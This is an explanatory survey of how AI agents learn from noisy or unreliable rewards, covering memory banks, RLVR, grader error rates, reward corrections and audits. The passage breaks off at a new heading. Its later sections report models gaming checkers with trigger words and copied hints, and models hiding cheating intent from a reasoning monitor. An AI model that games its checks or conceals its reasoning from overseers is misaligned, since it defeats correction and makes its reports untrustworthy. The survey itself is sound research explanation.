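# How AI agents learn from experience when reward signals are unreliable

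## How agents learn from experience, and what makes a reward unreliable

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task by using tools to take several actions in an environment. It might search a bank's policy documents and then change a customer's record, or tap through a phone's menus to set an alarm. Most agents do not get better at such work by doing it, because developers set the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before release and rarely or never change them afterwards. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that an agent therefore has to work out a difficult request from scratch tomorrow, even if it resolved the same request today.

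An agent that learns from experience uses its past attempts to change how it handles the next task. To do this, it needs a signal that separates the attempts that went well from those that went badly. In programming and mathematics, a computer can often provide that signal by running the code or comparing the answer with a key. Most other work has no answer key, and any signal that exists may come late or often be wrong.

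### The learning loop

The agent receives a task and attempts it. The full record of what the agent saw and did, in order, is its trajectory. A grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward. The agent is updated based on the reward, then attempts the next task.

Tablan and colleagues ran this loop on simulated banking requests. A second language model plays a customer with a hidden goal. The agent talks to this customer, searches about 700 policy documents and calls tools that read and change a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the correct one and returns a single bit indicating whether they match. The agent then uses that bit and the transcript to write a rule for next time.

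### Where the learning is kept

In that experiment the learning went into a text store and the weights stayed as they were. The other option is to change the weights, and the usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifier, meaning an automatic procedure such as a test suite or an answer comparison, accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes accepted attempts more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out one round of the common version. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, each attempt gets a reward, and the training program works out how far each one stands above or below its group:

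advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the verifier accepts two attempts out of eight, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two accepted attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. The update makes the accepted attempts more likely and the rejected ones less likely. This calculation doesn't use ground truth, meaning whether an attempt really achieved the task. If one of the two accepted attempts was wrong, training reinforces it as strongly as the right one.

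Learning through text needs a memory bank, a store of past attempts or lessons that the agent searches before or during a new task. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the agent's next action as depending on its standing instructions, what it observes and what it retrieves from the store. The entries may be raw trajectories, critiques of single attempts, or general rules drawn from many similar attempts. Tablan and colleagues' agent writes one when-then rule per conversation. When its only feedback is a one-bit verdict of failure, it may record what to avoid but not what to do instead, since it has no way of knowing. ReasoningBank, a related system, gets its verdicts from an LLM judge, a language model that scores the attempt, usually without knowing the right answer.

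Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a model's weights are also a form of memory, but they think retraining is too slow for most live uses. Tablan and colleagues add the cost of training hardware, the risk that new training erases old skills, and the need for new evaluations and safety checks after every update. They work for a company that sells agent memory, so they have an interest in criticizing retraining, though none of these objections looks wrong. Agents can also combine stored memory with retraining. A table in *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts existing methods by what they update, and it lists MAGE as updating only its memory and AgentEvolver as also using stored experience to train its weights.

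Self-correction means finding and repairing one's own error within a task, before the final answer. An agent that notices a mistyped account number and retypes it has corrected itself, but it will be no better on the next task unless the episode also changes its memory or weights. Self-correction also happens before the result has been judged. Tablan and colleagues' system discards lessons that the agent tries to write mid-conversation, to keep mistakes the agent is confident about out of the memory store.

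### Two error rates and a worked example

A grader that returns accept or reject can go wrong in two ways. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong attempts that it scores as right. Its false rejection rate is the share of right attempts that it scores as wrong. (Much of the literature writes false positive and false negative rate.)

Take an agent that succeeds on 60% of its tasks, and a grader that accepts 90% of right attempts and 40% of wrong ones. The false rejection rate is then 10% and the false acceptance rate 40%. Over 100 attempts:

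| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The agent appears to succeed in 70 of 100 attempts, but 16 of those 70 are failures wrongly accepted as successes. If it writes a lesson from each apparent success, 23% of its lessons will describe approaches that failed.

That 23% is not a property of the grader alone. With success rate *s*, false acceptance rate *a* and false rejection rate *r*, the wrong share of what the grader accepts is

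(1 − *s*)*a* / [(1 − *s*)*a* + *s*(1 − *r*)]

If the same grader is used on harder tasks, where the agent succeeds only 20% of the time, it accepts 18 right attempts and 32 wrong ones. The grader is no worse than before, but 64% of the attempts it accepts are now wrong. The share of accepted attempts that are wrong is therefore highest on the tasks where the agent has the most to learn.

The grader in the example misjudges 22 attempts in 100, which is poor but within the range reported for real graders. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with human labels on 931 attempts at smartphone tasks and found the judges wrong on 9% to 24%, depending on the judging method and the underlying model. In mathematics, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites a language-model verifier with 33.6%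 false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections.

### Four faults of a reward

The two rates count a grader's mistakes without describing them, and they miss some problems altogether.

A chance error has nothing to do with what the agent did. For example, if a server timeout makes a test fail one run in twenty, the test rejects one good program in twenty, regardless of which program it is. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise this way, as error whose probability depends only on whether the output is right, not on the task or anything else about the output. Such errors tend to average out when training pools thousands of attempts. Averaging helps a memory bank less, because the agent may write a lesson from one attempt and one verdict.

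A systematic error depends on some feature of the attempt. Egashira and colleagues built one verifier that accepted any output containing a chosen word, such as "python", even if the answer was wrong, and another that rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark. Such errors do not average out with more data. The agent can also learn to produce the chosen word, which raises the false acceptance rate during training and soon makes a measurement taken at the start out of date.

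Systematic errors arise even when no one introduces them deliberately. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five LLM judges could tell real successes from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, and giving them the full task specification did not help. They treated long, complicated runs of tool calls as evidence of completion, whether or not any call had changed anything. An agent that failed after many tool calls was therefore more likely to be judged successful than one that stopped early and reported that it had not finished.

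Even a perfectly accurate reward can be sparse, meaning that it arrives only for successes and successes are rare. Suppose an agent solves a task once in a hundred tries, and training uses groups of eight attempts. About 92 in every 100 groups will contain no success. Every attempt in such a group has the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. Gupta and Joshi note that groups like this are common even with a correct verifier. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, an agent that never succeeds never starts learning, because it has no successes to amplify. This is a realistic possibility, since the agent without memory failed all four of its tries on 84 of the 97 banking tasks.

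Delay means that the reward comes long after the action that earned it. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) measures delay as the number of steps between an action and its reward, and separates it from slow verification, where the check itself takes a long time. A tutoring agent, for example, might pick a bad exercise in the first week and see an exam result in the twelfth. The result may be accurate, but it reflects every choice the agent made in between, good and bad. Working out which decisions caused an outcome is the problem of credit assignment, which also occurs in short tasks. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents to operate desktop software by giving one reward after the last screenshot for a task's whole sequence of clicks and keystrokes.

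### Who or what supplies the reward

An executed test runs the agent's code or inspects the state the agent left a machine or database in. It needs an executable environment, where the agent's actions really run and a program can observe their effects. Unit tests cover only some of the cases a program must handle, as Rad and colleagues stress, so a wrong program can pass. Correct attempts can also fail. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the 150, the checker had rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. One agent was marked as failing even though it listed the correct five book recommendations. Another had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

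These figures give the share of rejections that were wrong, which differs from the false rejection rate. In the worked example, 6 of the 30 rejections (20%) are wrong, while the false rejection rate is 10%. Dong and colleagues audited only recorded failures, so they did not measure how many recorded successes were false.

Desktop and phone software rarely gives a machine-readable sign that a task is complete, so for many tasks a person or a model has to look at the screen, which is the usual reason for using an LLM judge. Judges differ in the direction of their mistakes as well as the number. Wang and colleagues examined the attempts that nearly every judging method got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of 48 such cases were successes that it rejected, often because the evidence of completion appeared in the middle of the trajectory and the judge relied on the last screenshot. With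 Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that it accepted, for example where the agent had ignored a condition such as "nearest" in a request for a parking lot. Newer models may do better, but replacing one judge with another of equal accuracy may still trade missed successes for accepted failures. On the subset of tasks that had a rule-based checker, the checker was 94.6% accurate and the GPT-5-mini judge 92.2%, so an executed test is not always much more accurate than a judge.

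Having the agent grade itself takes the fewest resources, because it needs no second model and no access to the environment. Sumyk and Kosovan object that the agent would be grading with the same perception and reasoning that training aims to improve. The objection seems hard to answer, since an agent that misread a screen while acting has a fair chance of misreading it again while scoring.

People also supply rewards, often unintentionally. Tablan and colleagues count a customer accepting a solution, or an employee rewriting the agent's draft before sending it, as feedback that ordinary operation already produces. A rewritten draft is more informative than a simple judgment because it contains a better answer. But human judgments can be unreliable too. Wang and colleagues' annotators could replay every step of an attempt, yet any two of them agreed on whether it had succeeded only 88.4%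 of the time.

Rewards can also come from events in the world, such as sales or exam results, without anyone grading the attempt. Many current ambitions for AI agents depend on such rewards.

### The "era of experience"

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025), is the best-known statement of that ambition. They argue that good human data is running out and that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people know. In their view, agents need data that improves as they do, and they can get it by interacting with the world. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

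Silver and Sutton want the same outside mathematics, with agents that learn over months or years from what they call grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A health assistant might learn from its user's resting heart rate, a tutor from exam results, and a recipe-writing agent from people's reports of how a cake tasted. Silver and Sutton contrast these rewards with human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained on an expert's advance approval of recipes cannot discover a recipe that the expert fails to appreciate.

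This is a good argument that grounded rewards remove a ceiling on performance, but a much weaker one that they are reliable. AlphaProof's verifier was about as reliable as any that exists, but a user's heart rate responds to illness and a bad week at work as well as to the assistant's advice, and an exam result arrives only at the end of term. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier systems never moved from simulators with precise rewards to a reality where rewards seem ill-defined. They propose a learned reward function that picks and combines signals to suit the user's goal. The user's feedback corrects this function over time, so its reliability depends on how good that feedback is.

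Developers still have a reason to use an unreliable reward. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning after deployment, argues that developers who ignore the rewards their running systems receive give up performance indefinitely. *Echo* (2026) describes the obstacle. An agent working in an open-ended setting gathers plenty of experience, but no automatic mechanism judges whether its actions met the real objective. Tablan and colleagues' results suggest how much an agent could gain from feedback. With Mistral Large as the agent, lessons from the one-bit verdict raised the success rate per attempt to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory, and lessons from corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Tablan and colleagues chose a benchmark with exact verdicts to test whether feedback of this form is enough to learn from, so their results don't show how much of the gain would remain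 with a grader that accepts 40% of failures.

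## Training on automatic checks that make mistakes

The effects of an unreliable reward are easiest to see in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because mathematics problems come with answer keys. Experimenters can corrupt the reward on purpose, train a model on it and still count how many of the model's answers are right. Most of these experiments use models that write one solution and stop, so applying the results to agents that act through tools requires extrapolation. Some of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed audited the checkers that score agents, but none measured how those checkers' errors affect an agent's training.

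### One round of training

In each round, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and the training program computes the advantages described earlier. If the checker accepts two of eight solutions, the advantages are +1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the other six.

The program then assigns each solution's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that solution. It adjusts the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. A rule called clipping limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Many developers also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the model before this training. The updated model then writes new solutions for the next round.

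Every step in a solution shares one advantage, so training reinforces a mistaken step in an accepted solution as much as a correct one. The model also generates its own training data, so solutions the checker accepts become more common in the next round, where the checker can accept them again. This loop improves the model when the checker is accurate, but it can also spread wrong answers that the checker accepts.

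### Errors that strike at random

Suppose a checker has false acceptance rate *a* and false rejection rate *b*, and that these rates are the same for every attempt. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts, the accepted attempts consist of (1 − *b*)*p* right ones and *a*(1 − *p*) wrong ones. The observed success rate is therefore

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, a true success rate of 0.3 appears as 0.41, and a true rate of 0.5 appears as 0.55. Both measured rates are too high, but the better policy (a model's current way of responding) still scores higher, and training depends mostly on that ranking. However, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14, so telling the two policies apart with the same confidence takes a little over twice as many attempts.

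The order holds as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. At 1, the checker accepts right and wrong attempts equally often, so the reward carries no information. Above 1, it favors wrong attempts. Rad and colleagues write J for the factor 1 − *a* − *b*. Their analysis predicts that the speed of learning is proportional to J, so learning stops when J is zero and goes backwards when J is negative.

Gupta and Joshi's experiments on code generation mostly agreed with the formula, with one difference that matters for choosing a checker. At J = 0.3, the formula treats two faulty checkers as equally informative, but the model scored 14.6 when most of the checker's errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections. With no checker errors, it scored 20.8.

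### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both rates can run the formula backwards, replacing each reward *r* with

(*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

The reward for a right attempt averages 1 − *b*, so its corrected reward averages (1 − *b* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*), which is 1. The reward for a wrong attempt averages *a*, so its corrected reward averages 0. The correction is unbiased because these averages match the rewards a perfect checker would give. With the rates above, the corrected reward is about 1.14 for an acceptance and −0.29 for a rejection. A right attempt gets 1.14 nine times in ten and −0.29 the other time, for an average of 1.

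*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the backward correction. Its practical weaknesses are that it needs both error rates and that, when *a* + *b* approaches 1, dividing by a small number makes individual rewards very large. At *a* + *b* = 0.9, an acceptance and a rejection differ by 10 points of reward instead of 1.

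Their forward correction needs only the false rejection rate, *b*. It gives an accepted attempt the weight *b* and a rejected one the weight *b* − 1. With *b* = 0.1, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. A right attempt then averages zero, while a wrong attempt, which this checker accepts one time in five, averages −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong attempts less likely. It has no direct effect on right attempts on average, but they become more likely because the probabilities of all possible solutions sum to one.

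Neither correction has any effect if a developer feeds the corrected rewards into the usual advantage calculation, because subtracting the group's mean undoes any shift and dividing by its standard deviation undoes any rescaling. In the example with two acceptances out of eight, corrected rewards of 1.14 and −0.29 become +1.73 and −0.58, the same values that the uncorrected rewards produce. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the group standardization and apply the corrected values directly to the update.

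Both corrections multiply the reward by a constant and add another constant. Multiplying changes the size of the update, and adding a constant has no effect on average. With constant error rates, the corrected and uncorrected updates should therefore point the same way, and Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Cai and colleagues accept the point about constants for an idealized update, but reply that real training has small groups, clipping and a KL penalty, all of which respond to the size and sign of the advantage. That is a fair answer, but it means the unbiasedness proof explains less of the result than it seems to.

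They estimate *b* during training through what they call appeals. The program sends a random 10% of the rejected solutions to TinyV, a small language model trained to recognize right answers that a rule-based checker rejects. The program then multiplies the number of verdicts TinyV overturns by ten to estimate how many right solutions the checker rejected. For example, if the checker accepts 400 solutions and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 12 of the 60 it reviews, the program estimates that the checker rejected 120 of 520 right solutions, so *b* is about 23%. The program averages this estimate over recent rounds because the outputs of the model being trained keep changing. The method assumes that nearly everything the rule-based checker accepts is right, which is reasonable for matching answers in mathematics but not for software tests that leave many cases unchecked.

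The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with one try per problem, were:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | LLM judge | Appeals only | Appeals with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
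| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Training with the forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than ordinary training on the rule-based checker. Overturning rejections without the correction lowered the score for three of the four models, possibly because TinyV also accepts some wrong solutions. Training directly on an LLM judge's verdicts did worse than training on the rules in every case and left the Llama model with a lower score than before training. The gain from the correction is less clear when the model gets eight tries per problem. On that measure, ordinary training on the rule-based checker scored slightly higher for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model and for Llama.

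The effects were larger when Cai and colleagues injected the errors themselves. In one test, the checker accepted 20% of wrong solutions and rejected 5% of right solutions in some formats and 45% in others. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3 to 17.6, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9. In another test, uncorrected training cut Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9, and the corrections prevented the drop. These differences are large for a method that mostly rescales an update. Some of the benefit may come from dropping the group standardization, which the comparison can't rule out because it includes no run that drops it and keeps the raw reward.

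### How much noise training tolerates

Other experiments found that much more noise did much less damage. In the best-known, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Reversing 40% of rewards makes J equal to 0.2, so the formula predicts that the model will learn slowly but reach roughly the same result. At 50%, where J is zero, the model did not learn. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) similarly found that reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run.

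Zhu and Kang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion and called noisy data destructive. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Replacing 10% of the references lowered scores across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered scores by 9.8 points. In that last run, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right, so the model still received some correct supervision. The forward correction did not help in this setting, even with the true error rates.

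Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of error. A random reversal can fall on any question, and the model cannot predict which. But a reference answer copied from the model's own mistakes rewards a mistake the model already tends to make, every time that question comes up. Gupta and Joshi give this explanation, and it fits the results on both sides.

The formula does not explain every result. It predicts only a delay when J is 0.4, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at that value when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of rewards. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than reversing 15% of groups did. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found that random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring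 clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. A model's tolerance for reward errors under one set of training options is therefore weak evidence about other models or options, and 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, a paper that began circulating in 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned entirely at random. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has J equal to zero, so the model should have learned nothing from it. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

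Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. When rewards are random, updates that make a response more likely should cancel out those that make it less likely, but clipping limits them unevenly, so training slightly favors what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in a style that resembles computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same split between models. Random rewards, and rewards based on incorrect majority-vote answers, raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or lowered its score. The paper attributes this to Qwen having already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark free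 of this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The starting score may also have been too low, because Qwen's base models did much worse when prompted in their official chat format. Part of the measured improvement could therefore be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only marginally.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It argues that clipped training under random rewards mainly reduces entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability over fewer alternatives. A strong model may score higher by concentrating on its most probable solutions, but it may also settle on poor ones. The paper also argues that contamination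 cannot explain its results, since its training datasets are not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But the memorization argument concerns the test problems, which the model could have seen even if it had never seen those training datasets.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates the effect of the reward from that of the prompt. It trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or preceded by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The two versions ended with sharply different accuracy, although neither the prompts nor the rewards contained anything to learn. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that the instruction draws out mathematical behavior the model already has, which some random updates happen to strengthen.

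The mechanism is still unknown, and more than one of these effects may contribute. Under any of these explanations, a rising test score does not prove that a model learned from its reward, even when the test is separate from the training problems. To attribute the improvement to the reward, a researcher needs a comparison run with random rewards, more than one family of models, and test problems newer than the models.

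### Errors a model can learn to seek

A model can learn to trigger a systematic error, but not a random one. Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums of long decimals. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with an error-free checker. Random errors and false rejections tied to a common format only delayed learning.

When a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word, the effect on training varied greatly with the word. One of the models reached 85.6% with clean rewards, but leveled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% when it was "python". The results differed because a model that learned to open with "Certainly" still went on to do mostly correct arithmetic, while a model that learned to write "python" stopped calculating and instead produced a piece of code followed by an invented output.

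Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the true checker, of outputs that contain the trigger. If it is positive, outputs with the trigger are better on average than the rest, and rewarding the trigger usually stalls improvement without destroying the skill. If it is negative and the trigger is already common, training collapses. If it is negative and the trigger is rare, the trigger tends to disappear, because the model seldom produces it and the rewards for correct outputs steer the model away from it.

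The checkers' initial error rates did not predict these results well. One checker accepted any answer within a fixed relative distance above or below the true one. After about 50 training steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and improvement stalled. Egashira and colleagues then changed the checker to accept errors on only one side of the true answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained model was worse, apparently because training pushed it steadily toward answers that were too high or too low.

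False rejections can also change behavior, though usually less harmfully. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words until the language detector failed to classify the output as English. Accuracy improved in both cases because a reward still required a right answer.

The same collapses have occurred when no experimenter planted the checker's error. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against an LLM judge that tended to approve any response that opened like a reasoned argument. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Fine-tuning that judge on the tokens that had fooled it prevented the collapses, but a new search still found tokens that raised its false acceptance rate to between 8.75%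 and 31%. A judge's general accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model can exploit it. In one comparison, fine-tuned judges beat rule-based checkers on a fixed set of answers, but a fine-tuned judge proved exploitable during training.

### When accepted errors take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when accepted errors (wrong responses that the verifier accepts) crowd out correct responses. They divide all possible responses into correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. The model gives a correct response with probability *g* and an accepted error with probability *h*. The reward depends only on the sum *g* + *h*, however it is split between the two. The share of accepted responses that are wrong is *q* = *h* / (*g* + *h*).

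The analysis assumes that the verifier stays fixed, that it never rejects a correct response, and that training follows gradient flow, an idealization in which the weights move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Real training takes finite steps based on small samples, and rule-based verifiers often reject correct responses, so the growth results describe only tendencies in practice.

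A model can improve even as errors make up a larger share of the responses that the check accepts. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% and the error share rises from 20% to 25%, correct responses increase from 40% to 45% of the total. If the error share rises to 40% instead, correct responses fall to 36% while the reward rises. Moya and colleagues show that training produces this second pattern exactly when, at some point, the rising error share removes more correct responses than higher acceptance adds.

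For the error share to grow at all, the condition is

(*s*(H) − *s*(G)) · (*s*(G) − *s*(N)) + *q* |*s*(H) − *s*(G)|² > 0

Here G, H and N stand for correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Each *s* is the direction in the space of the model's weights that most quickly raises the logarithm of that group's probability. The first term is positive when a change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct ones. This can happen because the same weights produce all responses. The second term is never negative, and it grows with *q* because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of what the verifier accepts.

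In the simplest case, the model has one problem and three possible responses, one of each kind. It holds an adjustable number for each, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities: *e* raised to a response's own number, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all three. Raising the correct response's number increases acceptance at the rate *g*(1 − *g* − *h*). Raising the accepted error's number increases it at the rate *h*(1 − *g* − *h*). Gradient flow moves each number at its own rate, so the accepted error's number gains on the correct response's at the rate

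(1 − *g* − *h*)(*h* − *g*)

This is positive exactly when *h* is larger than *g*. The general condition gives the same answer. Its first term is −1 and its second is 2*q*, so the share grows when *q* exceeds one half. The accepted response that starts out more likely increases its lead over the other.

Suppose a model gives the correct response 10% of the time, an incorrect response that the check accepts 30% of the time, and a response that the check rejects 60% of the time. One update with step size 1 changes these to about 11%, 38% and 50%. The error's share of accepted responses rises from 75% to 77%, but the correct response also becomes slightly more likely, so even a test of true accuracy would show improvement. If the model instead starts at 10%, 60% and 30%, the same update gives 9.7%, 67.5% and 22.8%, so the correct response becomes less likely while the reward rises.

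The threshold of one half applies only to this small example. Moya and colleagues ran simulations with shared weights and 16 responses of each kind per prompt. When the error share started at 30%, it still grew, and correctness rose at first and then declined. Correctness improved throughout when the error share started at 10% and fell throughout when it started at 50%. A low initial rate of accepted errors therefore offers some protection, but no general threshold guarantees safety.

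### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot reliably detect the problem from the training logs, even if the logs contain every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient.

The proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier. Every response the verifier accepts is correct in the first world, while some are wrong in the second. Both training runs start from the same weights and use the same random choices, so they draw the same first problem and the model writes the same response. That response earns the same reward, so the first update is identical, and so is every later one. Because the two training records are identical, any monitor that reads only the record must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither. Its detection rate in the world with errors therefore equals its false alarm rate in the world without them.

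Even if we know that some accepted responses are wrong, we can't tell which ones from the record alone. Two worlds can produce the same record even though the accepted responses that are right in one are wrong in the other. Any guess about a particular response is then right in only one of them. An update that suppresses errors in one world suppresses correct responses in the other, so no adjustment to training based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. This includes the KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves from its starting point, whether or not the movement is good.

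The argument rules out a guarantee that covers every possible assignment of right and wrong, but not success on a particular task. For example, someone who knows that an empty page cannot solve an equation can recognize the collapse described above by looking at the outputs, because they have knowledge about the task that the verifier did not supply. The argument also rules out relying on a smooth reward curve, or any statistic computed from it, as evidence that the accepted answers are right.

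### Correcting with audits

An audit, which checks some accepted responses against ground truth, can supply the missing information. Moya and colleagues use the audited errors to estimate which change in the weights would make accepted errors less likely, and add that change to the ordinary update. Because correct and incorrect responses depend on the same weights, this can also make correct responses less likely. Their projected audit correction removes the part of the change that would alter the total acceptance rate. For a very small change, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors then goes to correct responses.

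The theorem assumes that audits cover every accepted error the model might make, and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward. The experiment relaxes the coverage requirement. Qwen2-0.5B had to translate six digits into a twelve-digit code, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers had first trained the model on examples of correct work, copying and rejected answers. At the start, it gave 30.5% correct responses and 39.1% accepted errors, which was already on the dangerous side of the threshold in the three-response example.

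After 20 rounds and 320 sampled responses, the averages over five runs were:

| Training | Chance of auditing an accepted response | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward only | – | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Unprojected correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Unprojected correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

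Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses from a model that was almost always wrong. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, was enough to reverse this. The audits appear to matter much more than the projection, which helped early in training but made no difference to the final result. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

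The task suited auditing because it contained one obvious exploit and the audit labels were exact, which a person's ratings often would not be. The 72 audits also covered more than a fifth of all sampled responses. Auditing the same proportion would be expensive if an expert had to read through hours of an agent's work each time.

Egashira and colleagues used ground truth more crudely, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. With one such step in ten, learning was only delayed where it had otherwise plateaued, but preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect checker at every second step. Even then, the model in most cases did not unlearn the exploit. It kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, and it performed well as long as the perfect checker was still used regularly.

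### A penalty on written reasoning

A developer might try to avoid the expense of audits by penalizing visible signs of cheating. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) tested this by penalizing a model when its written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer, showed signs of cheating.

The model largely stopped stating openly that it intended to cheat, but it kept exploiting the reward while hiding that intent. Because the penalty applied to what the model wrote, it could avoid the penalty by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong optimization pressure on written reasoning. Their result also matters for the effort audits require, because auditors can use mentions of a shortcut in the reasoning to choose which accepted attempts to check first.

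## Written lessons as memory: the methods and how well their gains hold up

An agent with fixed weights can improve by reading advice drawn from its own past attempts. After each task, a language model reads the trajectory and writes the advice, and a program copies some of it into the agent's instructions before later tasks. People can also read the advice and delete whatever looks wrong.

The reward has a smaller role here than in training. It determines whether an attempt leads to a lesson, and whether the lesson recommends an approach or warns against it. A model then has to work out why the attempt went well or badly, because a one-bit reward only marks success or failure. A lesson can therefore be wrong because the reward was wrong, or because the model misunderstood an attempt that was scored correctly. These misunderstandings are a serious problem even when the rewards come from a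 benchmark's own checker.

### Reflexion and ExpeL

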